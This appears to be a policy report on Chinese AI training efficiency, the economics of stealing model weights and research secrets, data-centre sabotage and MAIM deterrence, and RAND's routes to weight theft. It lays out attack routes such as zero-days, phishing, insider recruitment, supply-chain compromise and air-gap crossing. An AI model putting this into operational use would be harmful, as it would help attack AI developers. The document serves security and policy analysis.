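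The $5.6 million also excludes the cost of buying the hardware. A company that keeps 2,048 chips all year for research pays for about 17.9 million chip-hours, or $36 million at the same rate of $2 per chip-hour, however short the final run is. The $5.6 million is closer to what a rival would pay to repeat the run if it already had DeepSeek's code, data and know-how.

Money may not have been DeepSeek's main constraint. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes the company's chief executive as saying that "money has never been the problem for us" and that the problem was the ban on shipments of advanced chips.

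### Kimi K3 and its 2.5-fold gain

Chinese developers have used much of what they saved to build larger models. Moonshot's K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active for each token, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). K2 had 1.04 trillion, with 32.6 billion active, so K3 uses about 3.2 times as many operations per token.

Moonshot also claims that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient to train as K2. The company fitted curves showing how each design's error falls as compute increases. On those curves, K3's design reaches K2's error with about 40% of the operations. K2 took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations by the rule, so K3's design should match its error with about 1.2 × 10²⁴.

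The claimed gain is based on Moonshot's own measurements and is attributed jointly to the new architecture, better data and a better training recipe. A lower error in predicting text also does not always produce a matching improvement on useful tasks.

Nobody outside Moonshot can repeat the DeepSeek-V3 calculation for K3. *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, an article from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, points out that Moonshot has not disclosed how many tokens, chips or chip-hours it used, or what type of chip. If Moonshot used 33 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did for V4 Pro, K3's pre-training took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations, six times as many as DeepSeek-V3's.

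| Model | Released | Total parameters | Active per token | Training tokens | Pre-training operations, by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
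| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Undisclosed | 6.3 × 10²³ per trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 2026 | 552 billion | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

The last row assumes that the model used all 16 billion active parameters for every training token. It leaves out a separate 196-billion-parameter lookup memory, which adds little arithmetic.

### Does China need far less compute?

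The usual evidence that Chinese developers have cut compute is a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1-405B, which the American company Meta released five months earlier. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* points out that Llama took 30.84 million hours on H100 chips, 11 times as many chip-hours as V3, and performed no better.

Nearly all of that difference comes from V3's mixture-of-experts design, which uses only some of the model's parameters on each token. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters on every token, 11 times as many as V3, and both models trained on about 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's other engineering was a considerable achievement, because it got about as many operations from each chip-hour as Meta did despite slower links. Mixture of experts is not a Chinese invention, and the DeepSeek-V3 report itself compares its design with GShard, an earlier one from Google. The difference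 in compute therefore reflects Meta's choice of design more than a difference between the two countries.

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of performance is falling for developers everywhere, including in the United States. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that it halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. The central estimate implies a 2.8-fold fall each year. K3 came out a year after K2, so Moonshot's 2.5-fold gain is roughly in line with that trend.

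The gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and xAI's Grok 4 is harder to explain. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took more than 50 times as many operations as the rule gives for V4 Pro. CAISI placed V4 Pro near GPT-5, which came out within weeks of Grok 4. Eight months of the general trend would account for only a factor of two of that gap.

Part of the remaining difference arises because Grok 4's total includes a very large amount of post-training, while the rule counts only pre-training for V4 Pro. xAI also used an unusually large amount of compute, even by American standards. Developers who follow the leaders can skip experiments the leaders have already run, and distillation (training on another model's outputs) may have given Chinese developers some of the benefit of American compute. These explanations may not cover the whole gap, and DeepSeek probably also gets more from its chips than xAI did.

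When Chinese developers publish how they cut compute and cost, developers in other countries can use the same methods. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter Korean model that uses DeepSeek's compressed attention and Moonshot's smaller number of attention heads. Its developer planned to train it in about 70 days on 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips. American companies can also combine the published methods with their own secret ones, which Chinese developers have no access to unless someone leaks or steals them.

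A Chinese developer can probably build a model some months behind the frontier for a small fraction of what the first equally capable model cost. There is much less evidence that China could take the lead with less compute than its rivals, which can apply the same savings to far more chips.

### Cheaper running

A developer pays to train a model once but pays to run it every time someone uses it, and spending more on training can lower the running cost. DeepSeek spent extra on training V4.1-Flash to get a small model that is cheap to run. It used 45 trillion tokens, more than for the much larger V4 Pro. In DeepSeek's own tests, the base version of V4.1-Flash roughly matches that of V4 Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding.

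V4.1-Flash also uses only 8 billion parameters for each token it reads and 16 billion for each token it writes. Using fewer parameters for reading suits agents, which may read long files and search results to write a few lines.

Storing work for reuse saves more. Kimi, Moonshot's product site, lists K3 at $3 per million tokens of new input, but $0.30 for input the system has already processed and cached. It reports that more than 90 per cent of input in coding work comes from the cache. At 90 per cent, input costs an average of $0.57 per million tokens. Output costs $15 per million tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, K3 cost $2.03 per task, half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to a summary of Moonshot's report, also titled *Kimi K3*. But these are prices, and Moonshot could be charging less than it costs to run the model.

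Moonshot is still short of chips despite lower running costs. DIGITIMES's *Kimi K3 surge traces to Moonshot AI's GTC roadmap* (2026) reports that so many people signed up within days of K3's release that the company stopped accepting new subscribers.

### Which chips trained K3?

InfoQ reports that Moonshot trained K2 on H800s. Reports conflict on K3's hardware. Bloomberg reported that Moonshot used a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips from Alibaba's cloud, and several of Bloomberg's sources identified them as H200s, the most powerful chips of Nvidia's Hopper generation. The Next Web reports that Alibaba denied supplying H200s but did not deny the deal.

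Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged on 22 July 2026 that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips, from the newer Blackwell generation that Washington bars from sale to Chinese companies. He added that it had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Neither Nvidia nor Moonshot responded to requests for comment, according to *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews. Tom's Hardware relays another report that Moonshot linked eight-chip Blackwell servers in several data centres because no single supplier had enough of them.

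A further set of documents shows Moonshot signing a deal to rent 32 servers with Blackwell B300 chips inside China, according to a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). Moonshot disputes the documents. At eight chips per server, the deal would cover 256 chips, too few to have done much of K3's pre-training.

Moonshot did not need Blackwell chips for the main run, although this does not establish which account is right. At 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed, 20,000 H200s could complete 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in about a month. That would take some 14 million chip-hours, or $29 million at the $2 per chip-hour DeepSeek assumed. Blackwell chips would still have been useful for experiments, post-training and serving users.

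Moonshot's plans suggest that it will need more compute. It plans to make its next model, K4, significantly larger than K3 and wants more Blackwell chips for it, according to *Moonshot AI reportedly eyes more Nvidia Blackwell chips for Kimi K4* (Chen, 2026). In early November it was reportedly looking to use Nvidia chips in Europe remotely (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*). It also had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, but dropped it after Washington announced a rule restricting remote access, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. China expects to quadruple its AI computing power by 2030, ServerNews reports.

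## Do cheaper models and a narrower gap make theft and sabotage more worthwhile?

Cheaper models and a narrower gap mostly don't make it more worthwhile to steal finished models. A rival that can cheaply build a nearly equal model gains little from stealing one, and its own work soon overtakes whatever it steals. Research secrets and unreleased models are worth more because they can speed up the thief's later work. A narrower gap makes sabotage more tempting, since a shorter delay would be enough to put the follower ahead.

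### What stolen weights are worth

The motive for stealing a model's weights comes down to a short sum:

**Net gain = S + (m × v) − K**

S is the money the thief saves by not building an equally good model. Theft also gives the thief a model of that quality m months sooner, and each month is worth v. K is the cost of the operation, including the expected cost of getting caught.

Cheaper training lowers S, because S depends on what the thief would have paid to develop the model, not on what the victim paid. At $2 per chip-hour and 40 per cent of an H100's peak speed, the compute that Epoch AI estimates was used for Grok 4 would cost roughly $700 million. On the same assumptions, pre-training DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI rated close to an American model of Grok 4's age, would cost about $14 million. The $14 million leaves out research, failed runs and post-training, but a developer that wants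 to keep competing has to pay for most of those even if it steals a model. Stealing Grok 4 would probably have saved DeepSeek only a small part of the $700 million.

Open-weight models lower the gain further, because the thief benefits only from the difference between the stolen model and the best free one. If open models are about eight months behind, a closed model older than that is hardly worth stealing. Banerjee applies the same reasoning to resale in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a self-described hasty overview. Another state might pay more than $100 million for a frontier model, but much less if it could download something nearly as good.

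The exception is any ability in which open models lag badly. Hacking was DeepSeek V4 Pro's weakest test, so an intelligence agency might still want a closed model for hacking even after closed models had lost their lead in mathematics.

A model that is cheaper to run is more attractive to steal, especially for a thief with few chips. Kimi K3's weights would fill the memory of about 70 H100s at 16 bits per parameter, but only 18 at 4 bits. A thief could shrink a stolen model in the same way, perhaps with some loss of quality. The thief could not easily add savings that a developer has to train into the model, such as compressed attention.

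A few dozen chips might be enough to run a stolen model for a team of hackers or analysts, but serving the public takes far more. Banerjee doubts that a thief could make money from a public service, because the original developer has more chips and could respond by releasing its best model. A public service would also risk exposing the theft, because a developer can train its model to react to a secret phrase, then type that phrase into a suspect service to check whether it runs the developer's model.

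Getting caught harms diplomatic relations and may also end the thief's access. Banerjee notes that developers would tighten their security after a theft, so an attacker might have only one chance. That is a reason to save the attempt for an unusually valuable model.

### An illustrative theft

Suppose a developer is eight months behind the leader, and both improve at the same steady pace. The developer steals the leader's best model once and continues its own research. At first, the stolen model is eight months ahead of the developer's own best model. After four months that lead has halved, and after eight months the stolen model is worthless because the developer's own models have caught up with it. By then the leader is eight months ahead again.

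Adding up the lead over the whole period gives a rough measure of the benefit. The lead falls in a straight line from eight months to nothing over eight months, so the total is 8 × 8 ÷ 2, or 32. In general, for a gap of g months:

**Total benefit = g² ÷ 2**

With a gap of four months, the total is only 8. Halving the gap cuts the benefit to a quarter, because the stolen model starts with half the lead and loses it in half the time. Theft would be as worthwhile as before only if each month of lead had become four times as valuable.

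A month's lead could become more valuable in a close race, for example if customers or armed forces switch quickly to whichever model is best. A month's lead could also mean a bigger difference in ability if progress speeds up, but that can happen whether the gap is wide or narrow.

The example assumes a single theft. An intruder who stayed inside the leader's network and copied every new model would keep the full eight-month lead for as long as the access lasted. Lasting access is worth much more than any single model, so detecting intruders early limits the loss even if they have already copied one.

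### Research secrets and unreleased models

Stolen weights are useful at once, whereas a stolen algorithmic insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "generative advantage". Its example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of answers. A thief who had obtained this method before publication would have gained no model, but could have made each of their later models much more usable.

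Suppose the same developer steals a method that halves the compute needed to reach any level of performance. The saving is worth about eight months of ordinary progress in efficiency, since the compute needed has been halving about every eight months. But leading developers also keep adding compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put the growth of effective compute at about threefold a year from better algorithms and fivefold from larger training runs, or fifteenfold altogether. At that rate, effective compute doubles in

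**12 × log 2 ÷ log 15 ≈ 3 months**

The stolen method is therefore worth about three months to a developer whose compute is growing that fast, and about eight months to a developer whose compute is not growing. Export controls that limit China's chip supply also make American efficiency secrets more valuable to Chinese developers.

The table assumes that the thief needs four months to build the method into a new model, that the method is worth three months, and that the thief's own researchers would have found it after two years.

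| Months after the theft | Lead from stolen weights | Lead from stolen method |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 months | None |
| 4 | 4 months | 3 months |
| 8 | None | 3 months |
| 16 | None | 3 months |
| 24 | None | None |
| Total benefit | 32 | 60 |

The result depends heavily on how long the method stays secret. If another company published it after a year, the total would be 24, less than for the weights. The two thefts are equally valuable when the secret lasts a little under fifteen months. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, some insights give an advantage for only weeks and others for years. The average duration therefore matters less than a thief's ability to pick the insights that last.

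A method is also of little use without the chips, data and engineers to apply it. The same RAND report cites an estimate by analysts that DeepSeek spent about $1.6 billion on servers. A thief without these resources could still sell the method to someone who has them.

Stealing an unreleased model can combine the advantages of stealing weights and stealing insights. Banerjee considers such models the best target when they speed up AI research. If the stolen model doubles the speed of the thief's research, the thief's own work catches up with that model in four months instead of eight, and the thief keeps the four months it has saved. The leader is presumably using the same model, so the theft may only stop the gap from growing. The thief also needs chips to run many copies of the model and test the ideas they generate, and China has much less compute for this than the United States.

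American agencies have less reason to steal Chinese models, because anyone can download most of them and they trail the American ones. The agencies would learn more from unpublished research, plans for new chips, or evidence of how much computing power China really has.

### What a lost month costs

Sabotage gives the attacker no model, so it pays only if the victim's delay is worth more than the cost and risk of the attack. If progress depends on compute, a rough estimate is:

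**Delay = s × T**

Here s is the share of the victim's compute that the attack stops, and T is how long it stays stopped. The formula assumes that the remaining sites can take over the most urgent work, but a training run that needs one whole site could lose the full T.

If a company has 60 per cent of its compute at one site, a three-month stoppage there would delay it by about 1.8 months. If the site had only 10 per cent, the delay would be about nine days. A company that builds one huge campus is therefore more exposed than one that spreads the same chips over ten smaller ones, although the huge campus may be better for training.

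A country's AI compute is much less concentrated than a company's. The largest site, Colossus 2, has at most about 9 per cent of American AI compute, based on Epoch AI's estimates of the chips supplied up to the end of 2025. Stopping it for three months would set the country back about eight days. To cancel a seven-month lead, a saboteur would have to stop half of all American AI compute for fourteen months while China's progress continued. Stopping one leading company would not be enough, because Anthropic and OpenAI were roughly tied in November 2026. But if the gap between the countries shrank to a week or two, the loss of one very large site could decide which was ahead.

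The financial cost of a stoppage is easier to estimate. At $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, a month of computing is worth about $1.6 billion at Colossus 2 and about $120 million at Huawei's Horinger campus. Stopping the services that users pay for would cost more, since OpenAI and Anthropic together take in nearly $6 billion a month.

In a close race, losing a month may matter more to the leader, who has nobody to copy, than to a follower, who can make up some of the time by adopting methods that others have published in the meantime. Physical destruction may set China back for longer, though, because an American company can order new chips, but export controls could force a Chinese company to wait or to pay black-market prices.

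### The argument for deterrence by sabotage

These calculations assume that a month of progress has a limited value. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and AI executive Alexandr Wang considered a case in which the value could be almost unlimited because a country was trying to dominate the world through AI. They argued that the threat of sabotage would deter such an attempt, and called the resulting standoff mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM.

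Their argument has five steps:

1. A country that alone had superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people in nearly every field, might develop weapons that could overcome even its rivals' nuclear deterrents.
2. Rivals could not trust that country's promises. They would also be in danger if it lost control of the system.
3. Rivals would therefore rather disable the project than let it succeed, starting with covert sabotage and moving on to open attacks if necessary.
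4. They would be able to do so, because frontier AI depends on large, visible data centres and fragile supply chains.
5. A government that expected this response would hold back, and each side would have a reason to negotiate limits and inspections.

The main danger sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the work of designing better AI systems. A small lead could then grow very quickly. Either country could commit the sabotage. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* describes the United States threatening cyberattacks on Chinese data centres if Beijing were about to reach that point first.

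Nuclear deterrence rests on retaliation after an attack, whereas under MAIM the rival acts before the project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that objections about retaliation therefore do not apply. The threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage.

A formal model helps to explain why fear of a catastrophe might not be enough to restrain an AI race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) starts with a country deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike. The country breaks even when the prize from a successful strike equals:

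**V\* = (I + (1 − π) × D) ÷ π**

I is the cost of acting, π is the chance that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used, and D is the damage from retaliation if it fails. With I = 1, D = 100 and π = 0.5, the prize has to be worth at least 102 for a strike to be worthwhile. If D doubles to 200, the threshold rises to 202, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

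In the model's AI race, the damage from a catastrophe (D) gives neither country a reason to stop, however large it is. A country that waits is no safer, because its rival may build the dangerous system anyway. Supporters of MAIM want to give both countries a reason to stop by making attempts to win the race likely to fail.

### Would the threat be strong enough?

Suppose V is now the value of winning the AI race and sabotage succeeds with probability q. Leaving out any further punishment, racing still pays if:

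**(1 − q) × V > I**

If winning is worth 100 times the cost of trying, sabotage has to succeed more than 99 per cent of the time to remove the incentive to try. Leaders who dislike risk might give up sooner. But an early critique by Iskander Rehman and two RAND colleagues raised another reason the threat of sabotage may be weak. A country that stops voluntarily also loses its AI project, so if that is all it stands to lose, it may as well try.

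*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it, because developers can return to an earlier saved copy of a model and their chips are spread over many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, also describes two sets of war games in which the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects and both carried on at a slower pace. War games are weak evidence about real governments, but the result fits the calculation above, in which stopping one site delays a country by only days.

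Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat is not credible, for a similar reason. Neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can be useful even if it doesn't stop a project for good. Hardening data centres takes money and time that a developer could have spent on research, and a country that presses on through rising levels of sabotage reveals how determined it is. This claim is more modest than saying the threat can prevent a bid for dominance, and easier to defend, but it leaves open what the rival should do once mild sabotage has failed.

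Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reduces the dispute to three judgements. Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If so, there is a 60 per cent chance that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 per cent chance that Washington would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying them gives:

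**0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 25 per cent**

These are one person's estimates, and the result is sensitive to them. It would be 15 per cent if each estimate were ten percentage points lower and 39 per cent if each were ten points higher.

### Could a rival see the danger in time?

Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, progress in AI consists of many small steps. Wildeford and Delaney argue in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that a country could approach superintelligence gradually without ever giving its rival a clear moment to act. Automated research doesn't provide a clear threshold either, because people hand over the work bit by bit. MIRI adds that this warning sign might come too late, since a runaway improvement could be over before a foreign government understood it.

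Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections allow months or years, and that deterrence can work without an exact line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack would lead to a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a blackout is obvious to both sides, while a rival may not know what a data centre is training.

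Spying and satellite images can reveal a lot about the building itself, but Cottier and Bye's satellite study of Horinger left the site's computing power uncertain by a factor of four. Satellite images also cannot show whether chips are being used to answer customers or to design the next model. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, warns that a government might bomb a harmless cloud service or miss a real breakthrough. Spying to check on a rival's progress can also look exactly like spying to steal its research, so the monitoring that deterrence needs could provoke a crisis.

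Efficiency gains add to the problem. Arnold argues that chips and data centres are unreliable signs of progress because a better algorithm can replace some of them, as DeepSeek showed when its R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025. Efficiency gains also make a training run harder to stop. DeepSeek-V3's final run would take about six days on 20,000 of the chips it used, so a developer that lost one cluster could quickly repeat the run on another. Grok 4's, by contrast, would take about two years on 20,000 H100s.

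Restricting compute is therefore a weak way to control models some way behind the frontier. It remains more effective at the frontier, because developers have mostly used efficiency savings to build larger models, which still need very large sites. A breakthrough big enough to change that pattern is possible, but DeepSeek was not one.

MIRI proposes drawing the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Outsiders can observe both more easily than they can observe research. But this would have serious drawbacks, because the same chips and buildings run ordinary services, and governments would have to forbid or attack projects long before anyone knew they were dangerous.

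### The risk of escalation

A country that attacks a data centre has to consider what the victim will do next. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the American nuclear posture review of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might prefer risking American dominance to risking a nuclear response.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over apparently harmless research. They do not rule it out, because the United States accepted a risk of nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Clear evidence of an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would make either country more likely to take such a risk.

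Better digital security could push attackers towards more dangerous options. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), an earlier paper by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, notes that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Mazarr and two colleagues had similar fears about uncertainty and warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

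Hendrycks and Khoja accept many of these dangers but attribute them to the race for superintelligence itself. They argue that governments would consider sabotage anyway, and that agreed warnings and inspections would make its use less chaotic. Governments probably don't think this way yet. Mazarr sees little sign that either Washington or Beijing expects a sudden, decisive defeat, and Rendall and colleagues do not believe that China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

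A narrow gap reduces the motive for the most desperate attacks. If China stayed a few months behind, the United States might never gain the overwhelming advantage that would justify the risk of such an attack. Theft could help keep the gap narrow, as Delaney notes, although China might still have too few chips to make full use of the stolen models.

The two sides of this debate give opposite advice about protecting data centres. Delaney lists what a supporter of MAIM might recommend, including building data centres at remote sites, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and keeping security below the highest level so that rivals can see what is happening. Mazarr proposes mutual promises not to attack, along with dispersed and hardened facilities that could survive if the promises failed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller,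 2026) also favours making the AI industry more resilient over trying to win the race or slow it down.

The case for resilience is stronger under present conditions. A deliberately vulnerable site is exposed to criminals and other states as well as to the rival it is meant to reassure, and the benefits of deterrence depend on a chain of uncertain judgements. But protecting weights alone could encourage sabotage, because a rival that can still steal the best model has less reason to destroy the place where it runs. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war if it lost hope of either stealing or disrupting its rivals' models.

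## How can model weights and research secrets be stolen?

A frontier model's weights are stored in one file that holds most of the value of a development programme, but the developer can't lock it away because the machines that answer users need it in memory around the clock. The signing key that a software company uses to prove its updates are genuine would also be valuable to a thief, but it can stay inside one sealed device that signs updates on request.

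Kimi K3's published weights fill the memory of about 18 H100s at 4 bits per parameter, so a company serving a closed model of that size on 18,000 of these chips would have up to a thousand complete copies in use. Training leaves more copies, such as saved states from earlier in the run, backups, and files that a researcher made for one experiment and forgot to delete. Many staff work with the machines that hold these copies, although RAND points out that most uses of the weights do not require anyone to read the whole file.

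### RAND's 38 routes

RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways to steal model weights, which it calls attack vectors. The researchers drew them mainly from published work and suggestions from 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies. They included a vector if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for unpublicised attacks.

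| Category | Routes | What success gives the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Control of a machine, often as a first foothold |
| Compromising credentials | 4 | Everything the real user is allowed to do |
| Undermining access control | 4 | Forged permissions, or the means to decrypt files |
| Bypassing the main defences | 3 | A forgotten copy or an unguarded way in |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Control of AI software, or an imitation built from the model's answers |
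| Reaching isolated data and networks | 3 | Keys, conversations, or entry to machines kept off the internet |
| Physical access | 7 | Direct contact with chips, disks and cables |
| Supply chain | 3 | Entry through a supplier the victim trusts |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Help from someone with legitimate access |

Few of these methods alone would give a thief the weights. A typical theft would combine several, such as a stolen password to get in, a software flaw to gain wider permissions, and a neglected connection to send the file out.

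The experts also scored how feasible each route was for five tiers of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states. The scores assume an ordinary technology company with basic defences, so they overstate the danger to a well-guarded laboratory. They also describe a single operation, and a patient attacker can try many times. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of twenty would work is:

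**1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 per cent**

Real attempts aren't independent, because a victim who notices one will tighten its defences against the next.

### Software flaws and stolen passwords

Some software flaws let an outsider run their own program on someone else's computer. The most useful to an attacker are zero-days, which the software's maker does not yet know about and so cannot have fixed. RAND puts the market price of one zero-day at $10,000 to $2.5 million, depending on the product it affects. The Stuxnet worm used at least four. A company with several layers of defence can often stop an attacker who has two zero-days, but one who has fifty can break through each layer in turn and disable the monitoring.

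Both governments can collect such flaws. Chinese law requires people who find one to report it to the state before telling the company responsible, and the United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to disclose and which to keep for its own operations. These collections can leak too. Chinese hacking groups were using EpMe, a flaw the US National Security Agency (NSA) had known about, at least four years before its public discovery.

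AI software may be an easier target than most. Developers build it quickly from many shared components, and RAND considers even the standard frameworks, such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, unlikely to be secure. In January 2024 researchers revealed a flaw called LeftoverLocals, which let one program read what another had left in a GPU's memory, possibly including weights. Flaws in Ray, a framework that many leading AI companies use, allowed attackers to compromise models and steal computing time to mine cryptocurrency. The Ray attacks are among the few precedents involving AI. Most of the others involve banks, hotels, power companies and government agencies, so they show that a technique works but not that it would work against a frontier laboratory.

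Passwords and other credentials are cheaper to obtain than zero-days. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia, Okta and Samsung largely by deceiving people and hijacking phone numbers. For about $400 a month, criminals can subscribe to a phishing service that defeats common forms of two-step login. In 2024 OpenAI disclosed a phishing attempt against its employees that it linked to China (Fortune, 2024). Beijing has repeatedly denied American allegations of cyberattacks.

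More capable attackers target the system that checks credentials. The hackers behind the SolarWinds breach forged login tokens for Microsoft's cloud, which let them pass as legitimate users without stealing their passwords.

Companies sometimes make theft easier by exposing their own data. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data through one link with overly broad permissions, according to RAND. That is enough space to hold Kimi K3's weights 27 times over at 4 bits per parameter, so the size of a model's weights does not protect them from a mistake like this.

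### Suppliers, buildings and isolated networks

An attacker can also enter through a company that the victim trusts. Thieves reached the customer data of the American retailer Target by first breaking into its heating and air-conditioning contractor. Someone slipped a malicious component into a pre-release version of PyTorch, a software library used to build AI models, and the component extracted sensitive data from machines that installed it. An intelligence agency may even own the supplier. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a maker of encryption devices, and weakened its products.

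Air-gapping a machine, which means keeping it off the internet, blocks most but not all remote attacks. The security company ESET identified 17 families of malware that crossed air gaps on USB devices over 15 years, and it suspected that states were behind all of them. Air gaps also fail by accident. One expert told RAND that unintended communications occurred about 300 times a year on air-gapped classified networks.

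Physical attacks range from planting a device to an armed break-in or a military takeover. The simplest tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider full remote control of a computer.

Spies can sometimes learn what a machine is doing without touching it, from its sounds, radio emissions or power use. The CIA listened to an Egyptian cipher machine through microphones placed in an office below the embassy. Such side channels carry very little data. At one bit a second, a file the size of K3's 4-bit weights would take about 355,000 years to leak. A 256-bit encryption key would take just over four minutes, and a thief who had it could decrypt a copy of the weights obtained some other way.

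### Insiders

Employees can defeat many of these defences because they already have access. A foreign intelligence service might bribe or blackmail an employee, get its own candidate hired, or pressure the company itself. RAND is particularly concerned about administrators, lawyers and compliance staff with emergency access to encryption keys, because that access bypasses many other protections and some of these people know little about security.

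The experts disagreed on many points, especially side channels and how many zero-days states can draw on. They disagreed more about the most capable attackers than about ordinary criminals. They largely agreed that the risk from insiders was serious and needed much more work. That agreement deserves some weight because insiders also account for most of the few publicly known thefts from AI companies.

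### Secrets that fit in a sentence

Research secrets are harder to protect than weights, chiefly because they are so small. Moonshot published its finding that doubling Kimi K2's attention heads was not worth the extra computation. If the company had kept this finding secret, an employee could have told it to an outsider in one sentence.

Algorithmic insights are also spread more widely around a company than weights need to be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them as scattered across code, documents, messages and the memories of researchers and executives. Each laptop and chat channel is another place to steal them from. They can also leak without theft if a researcher says too much at a conference, or changes jobs and remembers what worked. Neither leak triggers a security alert, and the company may never learn why a rival's next model improved.

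The same RAND team identified 44 ways for insights to leak. The experts it consulted rated spying through people, and other routes outside computing, as highly feasible for every tier of attacker, including amateurs. An amateur has almost no chance of breaking strong encryption but may be able to draw information out of someone in conversation.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore set out a separate scale of five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each matched to one of the five tiers of attacker. This scale supplements rather than replaces RAND's scale for protecting weights (SL1 to SL5), partly because a thief can work out some of a developer's methods from its weights. A company may aim for different levels on the two scales, such as SL4 for its weights and ISL2 for its insights.

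The first two insight levels are basic precautions and good industry practice, much of which frontier developers may already follow. ISL3 adds formal document classification, a programme to detect insider threats, divided networks and checks on suppliers. It gives real protection against insiders and organised criminals, and an ordinary company could probably still manage it.

Under ISL4 and ISL5, researchers might need government-standard vetting and have to work in isolated, shielded rooms, with limits on their travel and on whom they talk to. Some of this may be impossible without help from the state.

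From ISL2 upwards, the main principle is compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the part of the secret that their work requires. A spy needs to recruit only one person if 200 researchers each know a whole training recipe, but needs someone in every team if the company divides the recipe among ten teams. Compartmentalisation can also slow research, because researchers often solve problems by hearing what colleagues elsewhere have tried. Strict secrecy is therefore worthwhile mainly for the few methods likely to stay secret for years.

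### The Ding case

Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the best-documented theft from an AI company. Court records show that he took more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, and prosecutors said he uploaded them to his personal Google Cloud account, according to Help Net Security's *Ex-Google engineer found guilty of stealing AI secrets*. The pages described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large models, and some allegedly contained chip blueprints, but they did not include a model's weights. Prosecutors said he began taking them while an early-stage Chinese technology company was trying to recruit him.

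Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that in January 2026 a jury took three hours to convict Ding on all 14 counts. Seven were for theft of trade secrets and seven for economic espionage, which requires intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* described the crime as theft for the benefit of the People's Republic of China.

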